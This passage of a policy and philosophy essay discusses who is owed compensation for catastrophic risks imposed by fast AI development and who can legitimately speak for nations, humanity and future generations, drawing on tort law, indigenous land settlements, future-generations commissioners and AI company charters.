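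Some communities also require more than a bare majority for decisions that are hard to reverse. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie between the United States and the Sioux required three-quarters of the adult men to sign before the Sioux could give up any of their shared reservation. Congress took the Black Hills in 1877 after only about a tenth had signed. Those who signed could not accept the loss for everyone else, and neither could a government that approved Fast in violation of its own constitution.

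### Risks from abroad and from within humanity

A country that votes for Fast cannot accept the risk on behalf of its neighbours. The neighbours do not accept it by buying the new medicines either, just as people who buy a factory's paint do not agree to drink its waste. A country that foreign developers endanger without its consent therefore has a stronger claim than one that voted for Fast.

The developers' best defence is that countries constantly put one another at risk. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, imagine ten drivers who each expose the other nine to a 5% chance of a $200 injury. Each driver imposes an expected cost of $10 on each of the others, and since they all impose as much risk as they bear, we could say the debts cancel out. Ten countries that all raced to build AI might be in a similar position. But a country with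 no AI industry is more like a pedestrian, because it bears the danger and imposes none.

Humanity's claim would be against some of its own members, much as a company can sue a director who steals from it. Even a director who owns a tenth of the shares must repay the full amount. The developers cannot defend themselves by saying that humanity, like the climber, is only taking a risk with itself, because humanity has no procedure through which it could have accepted Fast. A treaty signed by nearly every government would come closer to acceptance, but later people would still have their claims.

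### Putting a price on four percentage points

Suppose a country of 50 million people produces $2 trillion a year, and a catastrophe would halve its output for twenty years. The loss would be $20 trillion. Fast raises the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5%, so the expected cost of the extra risk is

0.04 × $20 trillion = $800 billion

or $16,000 per citizen. If Fast also brought the country early gains worth $1 trillion, it would be $200 billion better off on average. If most of those gains went abroad, it would be worse off.

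The philosopher David McCarthy, whose theory Handfield and Pisciotta defend, argues that people have a right not to have others impose risks on them, and that anyone who infringes this right generally owes compensation. The developers could pay the expected cost immediately, or they could guarantee full compensation for any harm that Fast causes. A reliable guarantee would count as compensation because it is worth something to everyone it covers.

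The guarantee is hard to apply when nobody can identify the cause of a loss. If five countries in a hundred suffer a catastrophe under Fast, we would expect one of them to have suffered it under Slow anyway, but we may never know which one. McCarthy's theory also permits payment in proportion to the added risk. Under that rule, the developers would pay four-fifths of the loss in each of the five countries.

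| Rule | Payment to a country with a catastrophe | Payment to a country without one | Expected total for 100 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost in advance | $0.8 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Full payment for harm that Fast caused | $20 trillion if Fast was the cause | Nothing | $80 trillion |
| Payment in proportion to added risk | $16 trillion | Nothing | $80 trillion |

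The calculation fails when a catastrophe would end the country, if we count only the income its citizens would lose. If a rich neighbour takes them all in and they prosper, they lose no income, so a 4% risk of that outcome counts as no loss, even though the country would lose its self-government. Calling the loss infinite does not help, because 1% of an infinite loss is as large as 5% of it, so Fast and Slow would look equally bad. We might count years of self-government instead. If the country could otherwise expect to last another 500 years, the extra 4% risk shortens that by 20 years on average. Slow then ranks above Fast on that measure, but we still have no way to weigh years of independence against new medicines.

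An average also doesn't show that some losses are permanent. A country that is poor for twenty years can recover, and ninety-five lucky countries could help five unlucky ones rebuild. But there is only one humanity, so if it ends, nobody will be left to help rebuild it.

The expected cost is also the same, $800 billion, whether the country's own parliament voted for Fast or a foreign company imposed it.

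### Paying before it is too late

Nobody could pay compensation for extinction, because no claimant, court or payer would remain. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The category also includes disasters that stop the legal system from working and losses too large for anyone to insure, such as a million deaths. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would not be feasible. Developers who expected to pay only for actual losses would therefore have little financial reason to worry about the worst catastrophes.

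Weil proposes charging for these dangers indirectly, by having courts award punitive damages when AI causes a smaller accident, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute. Suppose a system does $10 million of damage in circumstances that also carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A court could add $100 million, the expected cost of the disaster. This might make developers more careful, but the money would normally go to the accident's victims, not to the much larger communities the developers had endangered.

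Those communities could be paid in advance. Handfield and Pisciotta use McCarthy's example of Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of a fatal cancer. No sum could make up for her death, but she might have accepted the small risk in return for some money, so the scientists could pay her that amount now. A country could spend such a payment on food stores and backup power. It could also put some in trust abroad, so that if the country ceased to exist, its scattered people could still run schools in their own language.

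Compensation works only if there is a price that the community could reasonably have accepted. If Jones would have refused any offer, paying her does not make it acceptable to keep exposing her to radiation. While developers can still change course, they owe it to the community to stop imposing an unjustified risk, and paying compensation does not fulfil that duty.

Lawyers disagree about whether exposure to risk alone should ever lead to payment. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, reports that courts are deeply divided over claims brought before any injury, such as those over a product defect that has not yet shown itself. Scheuerman opposes compensation, arguing that risk alone does not set back an interest. *Negligence Without Harm* (2022) challenges the rule that a negligence claim requires actual harm. The ninety-five lucky countries have lost little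 that money could replace, so an apology and a safer policy might suit them better than a large payment.

If Fast was justified, it may be hard to show that even a country ruined by it is owed anything. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge risks in advance, as Kumar does, have trouble showing that the victims of useful but risky activities are owed compensation. If everybody had good reason to accept the gamble, the losers seem to have no complaint. A partial answer is that the gamble may have been acceptable because compensation was promised. A poor country could reasonably reject a rule that let developers hurry and leave the damage to others, but it might accept one that required developers to repair the damage they caused.

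### Paying the group or its members

Suppose the developers pay Rita's damaged country $800 billion. Its government could send each citizen $16,000 or spend the money on universities, courts and hospitals. Herstein would favour spending it on these institutions to repair the country, because what is good for individuals is not always good for their group. If thousands of young people used their $16,000 to emigrate, each of them might gain while the towns they left declined further.

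This does not require the country to matter in itself. Herstein thinks the harm to a group's members consists in the damage to the group, so equal payments to them may leave the source of the harm in place. Repairing the group need not benefit everyone equally. Where the group's condition consists largely in the poverty of some members, helping those members is a way to repair the group.

He allows for compensating individuals for what they have already suffered, such as depression caused by the damage to their group. Since these losses vary from person to person and are hard to assess for millions, he accepts that an apology or a uniform payment may be the practical choice. He also warns that if being victims has become central to a group's identity, repair may dissolve the group and deprive its members of something they value.

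Most of the resources in New Zealand's 1995 settlement with the Waikato tribes went to the tribes as a group. British troops had invaded the Waikato in 1863, and the Crown then confiscated about 1.2 million acres. The settlement included a formal apology, along with land and money worth NZ$170 million, which the tribes did not divide among their members. They registered some of the land in the name of Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, the first Māori king, who died in 1860, so no living person can sell it as their own.

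The tribal organisation lost money on some early investments, including a rugby league club, but by the 2020s its assets were worth well over NZ$1 billion. It spends part of its income on education grants and *marae*, the communal meeting places. The original payment was a small fraction of what the Crown had taken, so the settlement is better evidence that a group can use compensation well than that this group received enough.

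In 1980 the United States Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million for the Black Hills plus interest since 1877, about $105 million altogether. The tribes refused the money because they wanted the land back and feared that taking payment would end their claim. The award stayed in government accounts, where it has grown to well over $1 billion.

Some Sioux would prefer to have their share. If 100,000 people divided $1 billion equally, each would get $10,000, which would mean a great deal to a poor family. But the Sioux would still not have the Black Hills. Their refusal is good evidence that a community can have reasons to reject a sum that many of its members could use, though it does not prove that money could never be adequate compensation.

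Both disputes concerned land that a government had taken and could at least partly return. After an AI catastrophe, the closest equivalent might be a country's control over its courts, power grid and public administration, which developers could help to restore. In a country where no catastrophe happened, developers would have nothing comparable to give back.

### Sharing the gains with those who shared the risk

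Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a reason to compensate people for risk even if the harm never happens. They describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk from developing superintelligence. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if the development goes well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which urges policymakers to consider compensating people whom others expose to risk. The principle matters most when nobody could fully compensate those people for the harm itself, for instance because they would be dead.

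In the numerical example, the extra risk costs each citizen $16,000 on average. If the developers could pay only in the 95% of cases without a catastrophe, they would have to promise each citizen about $16,800 ($16,000 ÷ 0.95) to make up for it.

A successful AI industry might afford far more. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings. They also caution that charging people for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments. The developers could therefore fairly deduct from what they owe the value of vaccines that reached Azerbaijan early, but not the value of vaccines that their own country kept.

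The argument counts against AI windfall schemes that pay only one country's citizens. The Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in 2026, for example, would give the girl in Azerbaijan nothing, although an extinction risk threatens her as much as it threatens those citizens.

Bostrom and colleagues' argument gives less support to communities' claims because it concerns individuals, including at least everyone alive during the dangerous transition. A child born in Azerbaijan thirty years after a safe transition never faced that danger, although the country did. If Azerbaijan has a claim of its own, payments to the people who were alive at the time do not satisfy it. Part of the country's share should go to things that will outlast those people, such as schools, courts or a permanent national fund.

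Sharing power may matter more than sharing money. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They conclude that power should remain fairly widely spread. Countries plausibly have a similar preference. An annual payment that a foreign company could stop at any time might make Azerbaijan richer but less independent. A vote on how the company used its most dangerous systems could be worth more to the country than a larger payment.

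## Who can speak for a community that includes the unborn

If a company offered Azerbaijan a vote on how the company used its most dangerous AI systems, Azerbaijan's government could cast it. But the Azerbaijanis of 2150 will have had no part in choosing that government. Neither future generations as a class nor humanity has a government to vote on its behalf.

### What makes someone a representative

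The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representation as making present, in some sense, something that is not literally present. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey, in *Enfranchising the future*, explain that we can then attribute representatives' actions to the people they represent. We say that the American people have acted through Congress when it passes a law, but we don't say that a child has sold their house when a guardian sells it.

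Ordinary representatives can speak for their voters because the voters authorise them, can hold them to account by removing them, and expect them to act in the voters' interests. The unborn cannot elect or remove anyone, so a spokesperson for them qualifies only by being expected to act in their interests.

We can be fairly sure that people in 2150 will need food and medicine, but we know much less about what else they will want, and they will surely disagree with one another. Some might depend on AI companions that others want to ban. An official who claims to know what "future generations" want on such a question is probably giving a personal opinion.

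The philosopher Anja Karnein thinks there is a serious danger that representatives will find it convenient to promote their own agenda in the name of future people, who "can't contradict them", as the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025) puts it. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) contains an innocent example. It opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in the Wales of 2050, who thanks today's readers for making bold decisions. She tells them, "You said Cymru Can", which is the name of the Welsh commissioner's strategy.

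Ameerah also says that those decisions made her life better. The non-identity problem would make it hard for a real ten-year-old to say this, so Ameerah is better understood as representing whoever is ten years old in Wales in 2050.

An official may also do nothing for future people. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, argues that their representation will probably remain inadequate because nobody can hold their representatives to account. An official can neglect the people of 2150 and still retire with a good reputation, because they cannot complain to her the way constituents complain to an MP who ignores them.

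### Trustees, guardians, proxies and advocates

Several kinds of spokesperson might do the job without the authority of an ordinary representative.

| Spokesperson | Who chooses them | Who can stop them | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Whoever sets up the trust | Usually a court | Preserve something for later people |
| Guardian | A government, a parliament or a lottery | Usually the body that created the office | Protect people who cannot protect themselves |
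| Elected proxy | Living voters who stand in for the unborn | The same voters | Propose laws and vote on them |
| Self-appointed advocate | Nobody | Nobody, though a court can refuse to hear them | Argue in public or bring lawsuits |

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed that living citizens act as trustees of later citizens' ability to govern themselves. This avoids most of the guesswork about what later citizens will want, because even people who disagree about AI companions need some way to settle the disagreement. Karnein replies that respecting people's autonomy usually means deferring to what they want rather than deciding for them. A trustee can at least avoid closing off their choices. Such a trustee would have a strong reason to oppose a permanent handover of government to AI, but no special insight into how many new vaccines would justify an extra percentage point of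 risk.

Green House Think Tank's *Guardians of the Future* proposes choosing guardians for future generations by lot, as courts choose jurors, to keep them independent of political parties. A lottery would also make it harder for AI companies to get allies appointed. But the guardians would still be living people, who might want the early medicines that Fast promises.

*Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* (Ekeli, 2016) describes Andrew Dobson's 1996 proposal to reserve some seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Only members of environmental organisations could stand for these seats or vote in the elections. Dobson assumed that these members care about future people and know a lot about environmental problems, so they would re-elect good representatives and remove bad ones.

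Ekeli objects that environmentalists are not the only people who care about posterity, and that they disagree about what is best for it. Under the original scheme, environmentalists would also have two votes each, though Dobson suggested that they could give up their ordinary vote. An AI version would be even more contentious. Some people who think hard about the distant future want to stop building advanced AI, and others want to build it faster because they expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. Reserving the seats for either camp would settle the question before parliament debated it.

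Young people are another possible proxy for future generations, since more of their lives lie ahead. This is an example of what the political theorist Jane Mansbridge calls surrogate representation, in which a legislator speaks for people outside their constituency who share some characteristic or cause, as a gay MP might for gay people elsewhere. On climate policy, however, young people resemble future generations less than they seem to, because they might prefer sea walls that protect them in twenty years to emissions cuts that mainly help people in two hundred.

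Young people may be better proxies for the unborn in the choice between Fast and Slow AI development. An eighty-year-old with cancer has much more to lose from a ten-year delay in new medicines than a healthy twenty-year-old does. But if the danger is eighty years away, the twenty-year-old will probably not live to see it either.

Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, argues that none of these proxies really represents the unborn, because resembling people or agreeing with them is different from acting for them. He also argues that representation helps create the group it speaks for by giving it a voice and political standing. If the people in that group do not exist, their supposed representatives have duties only to something they made up themselves. He would represent children instead, because they are already subject to the law and will share many interests with later children.

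Dividing seats between the living and the unborn by population would not help. If a country of 50 million expects twenty more generations of the same size, the living are only one in twenty-one of its people, and equal representation would give about 95% of the seats to people speaking for the unborn. But a smaller share, such as the 5% or 10% of seats that Ekeli uses to illustrate Dobson's scheme, has no obvious basis.

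Self-appointed advocates need an audience that accepts them. In *Urgenda*, a 2015 climate case, a Dutch court let an environmental foundation speak for future generations because the foundation's statutes committed it to a more sustainable society. But an audience's acceptance is not enough for legitimacy. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that the international community recognises whoever controls a country's military as that country's representative. We also need some reason to think the people represented would accept the spokesperson.

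*Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (2022) argues, on grounds of similarity and motivation, that future generations would be most likely to accept communities already suffering from climate change as their representatives. An equivalent group is harder to find for AI, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. The Dutch parents whom the tax authorities wrongly accused of fraud, partly because of a risk-scoring algorithm, know what it is like when officials defer to a machine, but they have no special knowledge of human extinction.

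### Delaying a majority

One objection to all these offices is that they let some living people overrule others. A guardian who blocks Fast has opinions about AI like everyone else, and the patients waiting for its medicines may reasonably ask why the guardian's opinion should count for more than theirs.

Kristian Ekeli tries to meet this objection by giving power to ordinary legislators. If a third of them believe that a bill could seriously harm posterity, they could delay it until after the next election or demand a referendum one to two years later. They would have to present some initial evidence of the danger, and their opponents would then have to answer it. A constitutional court could reject the request if it found the evidence weak or suspected that the request was tactical.

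Under Ekeli's rule, any fifty members of a 150-seat parliament could make the rest wait before funding Fast. If Dobson's representatives held 5% of the seats, they would have seven or eight votes and could only persuade or bargain. Ekeli argues that his rule is compatible with democracy because a majority still makes the final decision. He also thinks that a majority owes careful thought to the people its decisions affect, and that a delay makes this more likely.

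This is a good answer to the complaint about overruling, but a delay can harm living citizens, who have ordinary complaints of their own. If a medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, 20,000 people would die during a two-year delay. Ekeli admits that minorities might abuse the rule and that it would do nothing if more than two-thirds of legislators were short-sighted.

For AI, the rule may also delay regulation rather than development. A private company needs no bill to go ahead with Fast, so a minority may have nothing to delay. Parliament would more likely be voting on a law to slow AI down. Fifty members could then argue that the law would deprive future generations of cures, and get it postponed until the company had released its system. A power of delay would have to apply to developers to be of much use against AI risk.

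Offices with stronger powers have tended not to last. Israel's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001 who could examine bills and delay those that seemed harmful. Parliament closed the office after one term, partly because legislators thought it interfered too much. Hungary created a commissioner in 2008 who could suspend some administrative decisions, then merged the post into a broader office in 2012.

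Constitutional protection would make such offices harder to abolish. But Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note that these offices get some of their legitimacy from elected politicians' power to abolish them. The unborn also cannot help write or amend the constitution that protects them. *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* concludes that full democratic legitimacy across generations is therefore impossible. This is surely right on a strict standard, though it applies equally to every constitution that has outlived its founders.

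### What a nation adds

Campos's objection is much less serious if the claim belongs to a nation, because a nation exists now, unlike the people of 2150. It can authorise an ambassador to speak for it this year and recall her the next, and it will still be the same nation when today's citizens have died.

We already attribute some long-term acts to nations. Britain finished repaying some of its First World War debt in 2015, long after the ministers who borrowed the money were dead. Few taxpayers objected that they had never authorised the loan. If a government can bind a nation's later members to a debt, it can presumably also make demands on the nation's behalf that will benefit those members.

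A nation's present members control the institutions that speak for it. In this respect, their government is like a company's directors when the company has a claim against them. The directors have the authority to bring the claim but strong reasons not to. Company law in many countries then lets a shareholder sue in the company's name, and any damages go to the company rather than to the shareholder.

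A similar rule could let citizens act for their nation when its government endangers it. They would not have to show that the unborn had chosen them, because the claim would be that of a community they already belong to. A court would still have to decide whether they were acting in the nation's interests, but courts regularly make comparable decisions about companies.

Some peoples already have institutions for this purpose. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, are known for teaching their leaders to consider the seventh generation to come, and Future Generations Wales credits their teachings with inspiring the Welsh law. The Kurds and the Armenian diaspora are in a weaker position because no single institution can speak for all of them.

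Finding a representative for humanity as a whole is even harder. The United Nations General Assembly comes closest to speaking for everyone, but its members are governments, many of them unelected. It gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would give India and China together over a third of the total, and neither system gives future generations a vote.

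### What courts and lawyers have recognised

The Philippine Supreme Court decided the best-known case, *Minors Oposa*, in 1993. Forty-two children sued through their parents to stop the government from licensing companies to log the country's rainforest. The court let them sue "for themselves, for others of their generation and for the succeeding generations". In Weiss's reading, the ruling protects future generations as a class, whereas Barresi took it as support for his theory of individual rights.

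On either reading, the decision achieved less than its fame suggests. The court only allowed the case to proceed, and the children's lawyers did not pursue it further. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has called the decision a Pyrrhic victory. The court did not need to rely on the unborn, because the living children could have sued over their own right to a healthy environment. But it extended the idea in 2010, with procedural rules that let any Filipino citizen bring an environmental case on behalf of generations yet unborn.

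In 2014, in a case about an American warship that ran aground on a Philippine reef, Justice Marvic Leonen argued for abandoning the doctrine or restricting it severely. He worried that a lawsuit in the name of unborn people might bind them to a result they never chose. He would have allowed such lawsuits only under conditions that included an imminent catastrophe and no possible conflict of interest among the people represented. A lawsuit against Fast would probably fail both conditions, since the danger may be decades away and future people may benefit from its medicines.

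In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an old case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court refused because the original case concerned tests in the atmosphere and France was now testing underground. In a dissent that Weiss quotes, Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote that the rights of New Zealand's people "include the rights of unborn posterity" and that the nation had a duty to protect them. These rights belong to a people, whose government already had standing to speak for it. Weeramantry also thought the court should act as trustee for future generations, as a domestic court does for an infant.

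The *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023), drafted by a group of lawyers under Sandra Liebenberg, recognise all of these holders. They define future generations as including "persons, groups and Peoples". Those who face a substantial and foreseeable risk of violations count as victims, even before any harm occurs. Anyone who wants to pursue a dangerous activity must show that it is safe, and the burden of proof grows with the scale of the threat. States must also let victims' representatives go to court.

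Under the principles, which mention AI by name, a state violates future generations' rights if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten their full enjoyment of human rights. Businesses must respect those rights too. This fits a claim over Fast better than any of the court cases do. But the principles are not a treaty, and the fifty-eight experts who endorsed them did so in a personal capacity. The drafters say the principles mostly clarify existing law, but many governments would disagree.

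Two international courts came closer to the subject in 2025, in advisory opinions on climate change. Such opinions interpret the law without deciding a dispute between parties. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate that protects both individuals and a collective interest of present and future generations, so individuals and those generations as a class both hold the right.

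The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations". The court said that states should take the interests of future generations into account, and that fairness between generations should guide how we interpret other rules. It did not declare that future generations hold a new right, either as a class or as peoples. Whether individuals or peoples could bring a claim would depend on the particular treaties that protected them.

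Other parts of the opinion may be more useful to a threatened community. The court said that a state that loses one of the normal elements of statehood does not necessarily cease to exist, so a drowned island's government might still be able to speak for its people. It also held that states owe some climate duties to the whole international community, which means any state can complain of a breach, even if the damage occurs elsewhere. If courts ever took the same view of AI, a country with no AI industry could object to a danger to humanity without claiming to be humanity's government.

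### The Welsh commissioner and the missing envoy

Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner in 2016 under the Well-being of Future Generations Act. The First Minister appoints the commissioner, who advises 55 public bodies, monitors whether they meet their own objectives and can review how they make decisions. The commissioner cannot block a decision, but the public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to meet their objectives.

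The act also gives individuals little to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it against a school's closure, a High Court judge described its central duty as vague and aspirational, and said it applied to a class rather than to individuals. Some of the act's goals, such as a thriving Welsh language, concern a particular community more than a class, since the people of 2150 could live well without the language.

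The commissioner's influence has mostly been political. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a new motorway around Newport, and the First Minister cancelled it in 2019 because of its cost and environmental effects. Her successor, Derek Walker, told the BBC that he was "frustrated at progress" (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*), and the national auditors found no "system-wide change". Walker has also said that the role needs more power (Big Issue, *Wales' future generations commissioner warns we're not doing enough*).

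AI has been one of the office's areas of focus since its 2023 to 2030 strategy. Knowledge Hub's *Cymru Can* (2024) summarises the aims as better public services, digital skills, and AI that supports human rights and fairness. *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the commissioner, Walker, went further and asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until national guidance and safeguards were in place. Two weeks later, a countryside charity supported a pause until the data centres' combined effect on the environment could be assessed, as Shipton (2026) reports in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*.

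This shows that a guardian with modest powers can put a question about AI on the political agenda. But the pause concerns the effects of data centres on Wales, and a company that could not build one there could train the same system in Texas. A commissioner for one small nation is well placed to protect its rivers but not to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe.

The United Nations could in principle act more widely. In September 2024 its members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of the Pact for the Future. They also took note of a proposal for a special envoy to promote the declaration. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* reports that legal experts wanted stronger language about rights. The declaration mostly refers to the needs and interests of future generations as a class, and gives them nothing they could enforce.

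The UN has not appointed the envoy. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, recounts that in late 2024 a senior official promised an appointment "in the coming weeks". In June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. The UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the organisation's finances. The General Assembly will review the declaration in 2028.

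The Secretary-General's office has been setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations across UN bodies. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations. The strategy puts a named commissioner in charge and includes checks on how major policies affect young people. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, contrasts the Commission's speed with the UN's delay.

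UN members dealt with AI mainly in the Global Digital Compact, a separate annex to the pact. Following it, the General Assembly agreed in 2025 to set up an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. These may help governments understand the risks, but nobody on the panel has the job of speaking for future generations. The UN's post for future generations is vacant and has no formal connection to the panel.

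### Companies that say they act for humanity

AI companies have been less hesitant to speak for everyone. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that the company's mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee or company director, must put another party's interests first.

If a trustee gambles away a family's money, the family can take the trustee to court, but humanity cannot sue OpenAI. In American law, the public that a charity is meant to benefit generally cannot sue to enforce the charity's mission either. That job belongs mainly to state attorneys general. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

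Both used this power in 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. They did not oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

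These constraints are real, but the officials who enforce them answer to the voters of Delaware and California, which together have about 40 million people, or 0.5% of humanity. A conscientious attorney general might still have no reason to ask what people in Azerbaijan want.

Under Delaware law, shareholders have a separate power to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its aims if together they own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. The directors do not owe this duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the company's public purpose. If a company chose Fast for profit, the people best placed to object on behalf of its mission would therefore be people who shared in that profit.

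Donors may also be able to sue over their own gifts. Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI in its early years, relied partly on his donations when he sued it in 2024. In such a case, the donor complains that the organisation broke its word to them, not that it endangered everyone else.

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, has tried to address this problem through a separate trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the company and some long-term shareholders could enforce the trust, and a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. Humanity is the intended beneficiary but has no way to appoint a trustee, remove one or complain.

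Even a company that sincerely tried to benefit humanity would not thereby represent it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without permission because the patient cannot give it, but most of the people AI endangers can be asked. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public about how its systems should behave. This was a reasonable experiment, but how a chatbot should answer questions matters much less than whether to build a system that might end the human race.

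### Who could speak in Fast and Slow

Suppose a country's parliament is about to approve Fast. It can speak for the country, but its members and voters will receive most of the early benefits, so they need someone to remind them of what they owe their successors. Parliament could appoint, by a two-thirds vote, an independent commission that serves a single nine-year term and has the right to see the developers' safety tests. The commission could delay irreversible steps for a year, but would have to publish its reasons. Parliament could then go ahead if it still disagreed.

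The commission could also support Fast if later people could expect to gain from it, which matters because a commission whose rules required it to oppose AI would be a lobby, however sincerely its members cared about future generations.

There is good reason to concentrate the commission's power on irreversible steps. A child conceived a year after a decision will be able to vote within two decades. If developers must seek approval for each new system, the people affected by the first decision gradually become the people who make later ones, and they can replace the commission. Publishing a dangerous system that anyone can copy takes that opportunity away, so the living have the weakest authority to decide alone when a decision is irreversible.

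When the developers are abroad, a country's own government is the obvious party to object, but it may be a dictatorship willing to accept $800 billion to let its people bear the danger. Other states might recognise the agreement, and the developers could say that they had dealt with the proper authorities. The country's people could fairly reply, at the time or fifty years later, that a ruler whom voters cannot remove has no right to sell their safety.

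Nobody has the authority to accept the risk on humanity's behalf. People can still object to it, because objecting takes less authority than agreeing. A passer-by who sees a demolition crew at the wrong house can shout at them to stop without the owner's permission, but cannot sign the demolition contract. Likewise, a Welsh commissioner, a group of Filipino children or a small island state can warn that Fast endangers humanity, and developers should answer the warning on its merits. These objectors would need much more authority to veto Fast, because a veto could deprive other people of medicines.

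The charter of an AI company can commit the company to humanity's interests. It cannot give the company humanity's permission to take the risk.
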